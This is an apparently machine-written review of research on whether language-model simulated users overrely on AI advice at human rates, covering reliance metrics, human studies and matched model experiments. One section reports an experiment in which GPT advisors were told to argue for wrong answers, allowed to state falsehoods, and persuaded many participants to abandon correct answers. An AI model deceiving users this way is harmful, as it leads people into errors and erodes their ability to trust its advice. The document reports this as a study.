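# Do language-model simulated users overrely on AI advice as people do?

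## What must a simulated user get right to reproduce overreliance?

A simulated user, or simulator, is a language model that plays the human in a test of an AI assistant. It generates the questions a person might ask and the decisions they might make after reading the replies, so a developer can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. Overreliance occurs when the assistant gives wrong advice and the person follows it. Researchers studied this tendency long before chatbots under the name automation bias, which covers both following automated advice without enough checking and missing what the automation fails to flag. To stand in for people in tests of how people and AI work together, a simulator must overrely about as often as they do. Whether current models do so has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

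### How a simulated user works

Simulated users are usually built in a few steps, as in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents in which GPT-4 plays the customer. A system prompt gives GPT-4 an identity, a goal and some preferences. For example, one customer, Mei Davis, is in debt, sad and brief, and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The simulator writes an opening request and the assistant replies. A program then adds the reply to the chat history and samples the customer's next message from the simulator. This repeats until the simulator produces a stop marker, after which a script compares the shop's database with the one correct end state. The simulator receives the assistant's messages but not its database look-ups.

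For question answering, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) simulates the user in two steps. The prompt tells the model that it is a human user trying to answer a given multiple-choice question with the help of an AI system. The first call asks for an opening message. Each later call supplies the conversation so far and asks for the next message or, if the conversation has settled the question, a final answer letter. A researcher can measure reliance by comparing that letter with the assistant's answer and the answer key. Other tests leave out the conversation. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) showed models the beginning of an agent's answer and asked only whether they would rely on it or look the answer up.

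Neither Mei Davis's prompt nor the ChatBench role description specifies how readily the user should believe the assistant, so the rate at which the simulator accepts wrong advice is a by-product of the underlying model and the wording of the task. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one with an AC adapter. The assistant picked the wrong lamp, and the customer approved the exchange without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues listed this among the simulator's limitations, but added that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge. The approval could reasonably be read as a simulator flaw or as realistic behavior, and we can't tell which from one transcript without knowing how many real customers approve the wrong lamp.

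In many benchmarks, simulators also rate the assistant after generating the user's turns. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two roles in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* and point out that a simulator can resemble people in one but not the other. Reliance is part of generating the user's turns, so a simulator that rates assistants as people do may still accept far more or far less of their advice than people would.

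### Why evaluators want one

Most AI benchmarks score a model working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued that the field should use more "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve a task together and are scored jointly. They expect such tests to push developers toward systems that augment people instead of replacing them, and to measure qualities such as interpretability directly. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, defines a centaur evaluation by its human participant, interface and scoring rule. The lab accepts simulated humans, but cites the lack of widely trusted human simulators as one reason these evaluations remain rare.

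Real participants are expensive. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 workers for their main study and paid each of them $5.00 plus $0.10 per correct answer. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, which averaged about 309 participants. A simulated τ-bench customer cost $0.23 per retail task at 2024 prices, and developers can run it again whenever they change the assistant.

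Measuring overreliance costs more than these figures suggest, because only the questions the assistant gets wrong provide information about it. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, only one in ten of the answers a researcher pays participants for helps measure overreliance. Human studies therefore become more expensive as assistants improve, which makes it more tempting to use a simulator instead.

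In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose using standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated humans for rapid work on the design of a collaboration, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They also warn that current simulators probably underrepresent the cognitive biases, fatigue and diversity of real users. This limitation matters much more for overreliance than for most other uses of a simulator, because these are the conditions under which people stop checking. Research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are most prone to skip independent verification under cognitive load. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, similarly suggest that people may default to the model's output when a task exceeds their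 time and mental capacity.

### Counting reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Someone short of time may use an answer from a system they distrust, so asking a simulator how much it trusts the assistant cannot replace recording what it accepts. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links overreliance to mouse and keyboard activity. Users with low overreliance read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had verified the response, while those with high overreliance kept going back to the model's text. A simulator that only writes messages produces no mouse or keyboard activity, and it can look something up only if the evaluator gives it a way to do so.

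The basic definitions fit in a two-by-two table.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (on oneself) |

The overreliance rate is the share of the bottom row in the left column, and the underreliance rate is the share of the top row in the right column. Older terms for the two errors, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997, are "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for underreliance. Underreliance gets less study, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats it as potentially just as harmful, since some users hesitate to accept predictions from models far more accurate than they are.

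Following wrong advice is an error of commission. Failing to act because the system didn't flag a problem is an error of omission, as when a lawyer approves a contract with a bad clause because the AI's list of problems left it out. A simulator could match people on commission and still differ from them on omission. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that descriptions of overreliance usually concern commission. Question-answering tests reveal almost only errors of commission, because the assistant nearly always offers an answer. To measure omission, an evaluator has to plant faults that the assistant doesn't mention and count how many the user finds.

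Many studies instead report how often the user agrees with the AI, which is simpler than either rate but leaves out information. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 40 of them wrong, and a person and a simulator each work through all 100 with its help.

| | Person | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 60) | 54 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 40) | 24 | 18 |
| Agreement with the AI | 78% | 78% |
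| Underreliance rate | 10% | 0% |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 45% |

The person's 60% rate of following wrong advice is realistic, since people in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without explanations. The simulator matches the person's overall agreement rate only because it follows good advice more often and wrong advice less often, and the two differences cancel.

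Users with the same agreement rate can have very different overreliance rates. If the assistant is right on 60% of questions and the user agrees with it 78% of the time, the overreliance rate equals 45% plus 1.5 times the underreliance rate. It could be 45%, as for this simulator, 60%, as for the person, or even 100%, for a user who accepts all 40 wrong answers and only 38 of the 60 correct ones. The switch rate, the share of decisions that users change after seeing the advice, has the same problem. Raees and Papangelis make this point about both measures, each of which appears in eight of their 22 studies. Validating a simulator therefore requires results split by whether the advice was right. It also requires enough wrong-advice cases, because a 15-point gap on only 40 of them could easily arise by chance if each question is an independent trial.

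The overreliance rate is further complicated because the person may have given some of the 24 wrong answers even without the advice. Raees and Papangelis lay out the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each either right or wrong. On what they call the traditional view, a person who starts wrong, receives wrong advice and ends wrong has overrelied. The "appropriateness" view, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, excludes that case because the advice changed nothing, so it gives no evidence on whether the person can tell good advice from bad. This view instead measures how often someone with a right first answer keeps it against wrong advice (relative self-reliance), and how often someone with a wrong first answer switches to correct advice (relative AI reliance). Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional view, ten use the appropriateness view, and two use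 a third.

The choice of measure can change whether a simulator appears to match people. Suppose that the person in the example already held the assistant's wrong answer on 10 of the 40 questions and began with the right answer on the other 30. The person then switched from right to wrong on 14 of those 30, or 47%. Suppose also that the simulator began with the right answer on all 40 and switched on 18, or 45%. The two look almost equally deferential, and the 15-point gap in overreliance comes from the simulator's greater knowledge of the subject. A developer who tried to close that gap by prompting the simulator to be more trusting would not be addressing its cause.

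Researchers can draw this distinction only if they collect a first answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this requirement into its definition of reliance by assuming that the human can make their own prediction on each case. But asking for a first answer may change what people do next. Chang and colleagues suspected this, so in ChatBench they had some participants attempt each question before seeing the chatbot and others go straight to it. A simulator that skips the first attempt is comparable only with the second group.

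When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. The standard measure for that is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person guesses that two towns are 200 km apart, the assistant estimates 300 km, and the person settles on 275 km. The weight of advice is the person's shift divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice, here 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined if the first guess already equals the advice. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't show whether the person was right to move. The same 0.75 improves the person's estimate if the true distance is 290 km but is overreliance if it is 210 km.

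### Level, effect and spread

Even with the right measure, "behaves like people" can mean several things, and which of them matters depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

The simplest standard is level fidelity, which means that the simulator's average rate of overreliance should be close to the human rate. An evaluator needs this to estimate how often a person and an assistant will fail together. The human rate depends on the task and on who takes part, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers. A simulator's rate should therefore be compared with the rate in a particular human study, using the same questions and the same advice.

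Effect fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the change in overreliance between conditions. A developer who adds a warning wants to know how far overreliance will fall, and may not care much where it started. Wang and Hu score the two standards separately. Their level error is the average absolute difference between the simulator's rate and the human rate across conditions. For the effect error, they subtract one condition's rate from another's, for the simulator and for people, and compare the two differences. If a warning lowers human overreliance from 60% to 45%, a simulator that goes from 30% to 15% has a level error of 30 points and an effect error of zero. A simulator that stays at 52% has a level error of only 7.5 points, but it would lead the developer to discard a warning that works.

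In practice the two are not independent, because a simulator that accepts almost everything, or almost nothing, has no room left to respond to a warning. A low effect error can also be uninformative. In the human data that Wang and Hu used, the subject of the question affected reliance so little that a rule ignoring the subject missed the human differences by only 4.6 points on average. They treat getting the order of conditions right as a separate, weaker test, which may be enough for someone who only wants to choose which designs to try on people.

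Real effects are often small, so a simulator would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to help choose between designs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Corrective overriding of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance.

The last standard is the spread between individuals. Imagine a group of users who each receive ten pieces of wrong advice and accept six on average. Each user might have a 60% chance of accepting each piece, in which case about nine in ten users would accept between four and eight. Or 60% of the users might accept all ten and the rest none. The overreliance rate is the same, but in the second group most people have no protection against a bad assistant, and training aimed at them could help a lot. Running one prompt many times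 tends to produce the first pattern, regardless of which pattern people show. Wang and Hu note that their 48 repetitions of a prompt are not 48 different participants, and in one version of their test they rotated through eight user descriptions that differed in traits such as how habitually the user checks answers. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulators with people only at the population level, so it remains unclear whether individual simulated users differ from one another as individual people do.

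A simulator that is tolerable on average can also be a poor stand-in for some groups of people it represents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries do τ-bench's retail tasks and compared the assistant's success rate with its rate with simulated customers. They measured task success, not reliance. The average gap was 11.7 points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. When the researchers changed only the model simulating the customer, the assistant's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%, a variation unrelated to differences between people.

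## How often do people accept wrong AI advice and skip checking it?

Testing a simulator requires a human rate to compare it with, and published rates vary widely, even within a single paper. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used one pool of 30 questions and found that some groups of people followed wrong advice 6% of the time and others 96% of the time. The groups differed in how sure they were of their own answers, whether they learned the correct answer afterwards, how well the assistant had performed before and whether it could argue for its answer.

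### Assistants that are always wrong

Participants in all four of the paper's experiments first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In most cases the advisor was a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment). The researchers told it to argue as effectively as possible for an assigned answer and allowed it to say false things.

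Over the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In two of the experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence. Among 123 students who learned the correct answer after every conversation, 95% adopted the final answer if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among another 128 students, who received no feedback, the advisor's record made no difference, with rates of 90%, 88% and 89%. These aren't overreliance rates, because the final advice was wrong for only about half the participants. But participants showed no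 sign of telling wrong advice from correct advice. Those who received feedback adopted 82% of the wrong final answers and 76% of the correct ones.

A further experiment, with 420 students, tested only for overreliance. The final question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who adopted it gave up a correct answer. About half the participants received a one-line hint instead of the conversations, which stated an answer without reasons. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the wrong answer.

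| | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

After four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, 48% of people without feedback let it talk them out of an answer they had been confident about, compared with 21% of people with feedback. For an assistant that was always right, the figure was 38%, but the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, so a simulator result of 40% or 55% would be hard to distinguish from the human 48%.

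People resisted some of the false claims. In the early conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the advisor adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they don't seem to have held its errors against it, since its record had no detectable effect on the final question. Students who received feedback and had the always-wrong advisor followed its final advice 61% of the time, yet then rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7.

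People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin warily and gain trust as the assistant proved reliable. In the first experiment with feedback, the share of disagreements in which people sided with the always-wrong advisor fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. A simulator given a single exchange should therefore behave like someone who has had no bad experience with the assistant, which on this evidence means deferring often.

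The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors who had the same instructions. All the decision-makers received feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisors in 65%, including conversations in which the advisor supported the decision-maker's existing answer. When the advisor and decision-maker disagreed in their first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%. When the final advice was wrong, decision-makers followed GPT-5 63% of the time and human advisors 33% of the time. A perfect record made a much larger difference for GPT-5. Decision-makers adopted its final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors.

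This advantage seems to come more from what the model writes than from its being a machine. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisors. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the advisor was a person. About half of those who talked to a person believed it was an AI, and they gave way about as often as the rest. However, in an experiment with financial incentives, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it against the available information and their own assessment. It is unclear whether the label matters in general or only in some tasks.

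An ordinary assistant would probably mislead people less often than these advisors did, because it isn't set up to win the argument and may back down when the user objects. The advisors occasionally abandoned their assigned answer. When one did, only 8% of the participants who had disagreed with it adopted that answer, compared with 71% when the advisor kept defending it. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and in three of the four experiments they were undergraduates at one American university.

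### How much of the error comes from the advice

Similar overreliance rates can have different causes. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half AI-generated, and asked which were which. Each face came with a prediction that was right half the time. Some participants were told the predictions came from an AI, and others were told they came from other people. Those in the AI group agreed on average with 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions (45%) and 30.5 of the 40 correct ones (76%). How often participants followed the predictions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

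The advice accounts for much less of the 45% than of the 48% in Jones and colleagues' experiment. People in an earlier study, who judged such faces without guidance, were right 67% of the time. About a third of answers would therefore have matched a wrong prediction anyway, so the prediction itself accounts for roughly 12 of the 45 points. Consistent with this, participants who said they hadn't used the guidance agreed with 35% of the wrong predictions. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 3% of their participants would have changed their answers by chance, so nearly all of the 48% is an effect of the conversation.

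Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each participant ten problems with AI answers, six right and four wrong. They measured how often people recovered from an AI error by rejecting the wrong answer and choosing the correct one. On logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, recovery rates ranged from 27.5% to 47.5%, depending on what accompanied the AI's answer. The best group's overreliance rate, the share of wrong AI answers it accepted, was therefore at most 52.5%. It may be lower because people could reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

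The same researchers also used visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Recovery was only 16.2% to 37.5%, but this is weak evidence of deference because the puzzles were hard. A group that worked without AI solved just 24.6% of them, so many people who failed to correct the AI probably couldn't have found the answer anyway.

### Expertise and prior confidence

Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Those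 doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The average also includes doctors who didn't look at the advice. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice harms diagnosis even when doctors are free to ignore it. It is less useful as a target for a simulator, because a drop in average score doesn't show how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

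In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They reported that wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct first assessment at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate seems to be a share of all the assisted estimates, including the many with good advice, so it can't be compared with the 48% or the 45% to show that pathologists overrely less. For example, the rate would also be about 7% if an AI were wrong on a fifth of cases and experts gave up a correct answer in a third of those.

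The AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answer nearly as much as their own first estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice, on a scale from zero to one, of about 0.3 in general research on advice and 0.54 in a study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk.

Within a profession, experience does help people resist wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists,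 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. Training level was also strongly protective in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, although it involved only 20 radiology residents. More experienced pathologists also depended less on the AI.

Jones and colleagues, however, found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the advisor. This may not conflict with the mammogram findings, because the participants were mostly students, only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", and a few physics courses provide much less expertise than years of reading mammograms. Enjoying effortful thinking did predict resistance, but only modestly.

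Confidence in one's own answer had a clearer effect. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a language model would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. For people who started with a wrong answer, the chance of moving them to the right one fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Similarly, in a smaller study of 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with one's own.

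But confidence doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice, because they are often confident and wrong. In Jones and colleagues' data, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. People are also more likely to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where confidence protects them least.

### Skipped checks

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* logged the activity of 77 people as they worked with an assistant that gave them planted misinformation. These logs are better evidence of whether people tried to check the advice than their final answers are. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the assistant's material on the article and 20 in its travel advice, including wrong admission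 prices and attractions that weren't in the city. If a participant questioned an error, the assistant defended it. Participants had a search engine for the trip task, so they could have caught the errors by looking them up.

Participants who retained more of the misinformation in the trip plan typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and hardly edited the text. Those who retained less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the article and trip tasks, careful early reading was typical of low overreliance and never appeared among the patterns linked to high overreliance. Some people hesitated but still accepted the advice. In the ranking task, nine participants paused for a long time, typed and deleted some text in the chat window, and then adopted the assistant's ranking.

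These are correlations, and one of them is nearly true by definition, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph into a travel plan also pastes its errors. The researchers also limited the tasks to 15 minutes so that participants would need the assistant's help. The hesitation pattern still matters for simulated users, because expressing doubt about advice isn't the same as checking it. A simulator that expresses doubt in its messages might still accept wrong advice as often as these participants did.

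Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people check less when finding an error creates work. Their 2,784 participants reviewed ten values for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct any value they flagged as wrong flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't have to make corrections. Everyone had the same information for spotting errors, so the difference comes from the extra work. In everyday use, people nearly always face that work, since rejecting an assistant's answer means having to produce another.

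Beck and colleagues found that offering some participants a bonus for performance had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Participants who viewed AI favorably accepted more errors than those who were skeptical of it. Pearson and colleagues found the same link in their face task. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they had AI guidance, but not when the guidance supposedly came from humans.

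Difficulty and time pressure also discourage checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that clinicians defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to confirm. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of their image patches. Under the limit, wrong advice overturned correct assessments no more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. A simulator could match people's error count in this experiment and still miss the effect of time pressure.

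### How the advice is presented

Conversation makes wrong advice much harder to resist. Across all the groups in Jones and colleagues' table, 42% of people who had talked with the advisor gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who had seen only a hint. Results from tests that show people only an AI's answer may therefore not apply to chatbots. The model succeeded more often in conversations with early flattery, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random and can't say whether it was the cause.

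Explanations are less predictable. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study had four groups of 20 people, who saw the AI's answer with different supporting information.

| What participants saw | Correct AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 31.7% | 36.2% |
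| Answer and a language model's explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept more of the correct answers and correct more of the wrong ones, perhaps because they could check a written argument for flaws. On the visual puzzles, however, the group given these explanations had the lowest recovery rate, 16.2%, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a separate puzzle experiment, participants saw the AI's answer before the explanation, and the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

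Warnings and similar interventions tend to make people rely less on AI advice, even when it is correct. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and some received guidance that didn't state the answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling when to rely on the advice, and only on the LSAT questions.

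### Rejecting good advice

People also often reject correct advice. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study, participants who saw only the AI's answer rejected 37.5% of the correct answers and replaced just 27.5% of the wrong ones with the right one. They were both too skeptical and too trusting, so more deference would have helped them on six of their ten questions and hurt them on the other four. A single level of deference, adjusted until the results match, is therefore a poor description of people or simulators.

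In a randomized trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The trial doesn't show how often physicians underrelied on the model, because some may have rejected correct suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

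Researchers call the broader tendency to distrust and override algorithms "algorithm aversion". According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies of algorithm aversion find it, even where people know that the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Expertise may therefore make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. Feedback could involve a similar trade-off. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even though the algorithms still outperformed humans overall.

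How often people overrely on AI advice depends on whether they get feedback, how much effort it takes to check and correct the advice, how expert they are, how confident they were beforehand and what form the advice takes, so there is no single human rate for a simulator to match. A simulator's rate would have to change with these conditions too, for example by falling from about 48% to about 21% when the simulator gets feedback on an assistant that is always wrong.

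## Do simulated users trust AI answers at human rates in matched experiments?

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run it through an experiment already done with people and compare the results. Researchers have rarely done this with AI advice. The closest comparison uses a trivia game in which players decide whether to accept an AI's answer before they see it. Other matched experiments measure how much an AI's label changes a rating, how accurate people are with AI advice, or which of two advisors they bet on.

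### Rely or look it up

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed the game in *Rel-A.I.* to measure how the wording of an answer affects reliance. The player sees a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the start of an assistant's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", which breaks off before the answer. The player then either relies on the assistant or says they will look the answer up later. Relying earns points if the assistant is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking the answer up scores zero. Players knew that the points didn't affect their pay.

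Nine public language models often produced these opening phrases. The researchers sorted the phrases into three levels of expressed confidence: strong ("Undoubtedly it's..."), moderate ("I believe it's...") and weak ("It could be..."). In one experiment, 50 people each played with five assistants, which specialized in college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Each assistant answered 18 questions in its subject, four with strong confidence, ten with moderate and four with weak.

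People relied much more often on answers that sounded more confident. Depending on the subject, they relied on 83% to 90% of answers expressed with strong confidence, 50% to 60% of those with moderate confidence and 6% to 15% of those with weak confidence. The subject mattered much less. When both assistants sounded certain, people relied on the mathematics assistant 6.8 percentage points more often than on the law assistant.

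Two further experiments found even smaller effects. Players relied on moderate phrases about 5 points less often when the assistant usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7 points on average.

The game measures skipped verification more directly than overreliance. Players never see the answers, so they can't reject one for looking wrong, and the published rates don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the assistant's errors fell evenly across the questions, someone who relied on 87% of its confident answers would also accept about 87% of the wrong confident ones. In a real chat, people see the answer and may notice that it is wrong. But the assistant can also argue for it, which made wrong answers much harder to resist in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

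The scoring also differs from everyday use, where looking something up normally takes effort and produces the right answer. In the game, looking something up takes no effort and earns no points, so a player who wants a positive score has to rely on the assistant at least sometimes.

### Language models in the same game

In October 2026, Wang and Hu gave the game's 90 published questions to language models. Each model received a question, the assistant's subject and the opening phrase, then chose between relying on the assistant and looking the answer up. Every decision took place in a new conversation, so the models, unlike the human players, had no memory of the assistant's earlier replies. The original study doesn't report which phrase went with which question, so Wang and Hu assigned the phrases at random 48 times, keeping the original number of phrases at each confidence level, for a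 total of 4,320 decisions per model.

Wang and Hu used a different method to test a second group of models, most of them larger. They had each model answer A or B, where one letter meant "rely", and recorded the probability it gave that letter. They also ran each question with the meanings of A and B swapped and averaged the results, because models can favor a letter whatever it stands for.

The table gives the reliance rates averaged over the five subjects.

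| Player | Strong confidence | Moderate confidence | Weak confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B (written choice) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B (written choice) | 10.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B (written choice) | 19.9% | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| Phi 3.5 (written choice) | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 7B (A/B probability) | 11.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 32B (A/B probability) | 32.1% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
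| Qwen 72B (A/B probability) | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Small (A/B probability) | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% |

Most of the models were far more skeptical than people. Qwen 0.5B, the smallest, chose to look up every answer. Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B seldom relied on even the most confident answers, never much more than 30% of them in any subject. Phi 3.5 was too trusting of uncertain answers. It accepted 77% of those that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure it's...", compared with 9% for people. It relied on 86% to 99.5% of confident answers, depending on the subject, which is close to the human range, so it would have looked like a good simulator if the game had included only confident answers.

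Mistral Small came closest to the human rates under the standard prompts, missing them by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 combinations of subject and confidence. To estimate how much the results would differ between two groups of 50 people playing the game, Wang and Hu simulated independent decisions at the published human rates. The two groups differed by about 2.5 points, so Mistral Small's error was about nine times as large.

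Someone who knew nothing about the game and guessed 50% everywhere would miss the human rates by about 27 points. Mistral Small did only slightly better than that, and all the other models in the table did worse.

Mistral Small's errors were also concentrated in the cases that matter most for overreliance, when the assistant sounded certain. Its reliance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of people's on average with weak phrases, but 44 points lower with strong ones. An evaluator who used it as a simulated user would be roughly right about how people treat an assistant that admits doubt, but would greatly underestimate how often they skip checking one that sounds certain.

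### Too little response to confidence, too much to the subject

Going from strong to weak phrases lowered human reliance by 77 points. The largest drop for any model in the table was 35 points, for Qwen 72B, while Mistral Small's was 32 and Phi's was 16. Every model that ever relied on the assistant did so more often with strong phrases than with weak ones, as people did. But a developer who used any of these models to estimate how much a plain admission of uncertainty would reduce reliance would get less than half the human effect.

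The low starting rates partly explain this, since an acceptance rate of 43% for confident answers can't fall by 77 points. Extreme rates like Qwen 0.5B's also appear in simulations that don't involve AI advice. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a general benchmark of simulated participants, reports that simulated responses cluster at the extremes where human responses don't, and that using larger models doesn't reliably help.

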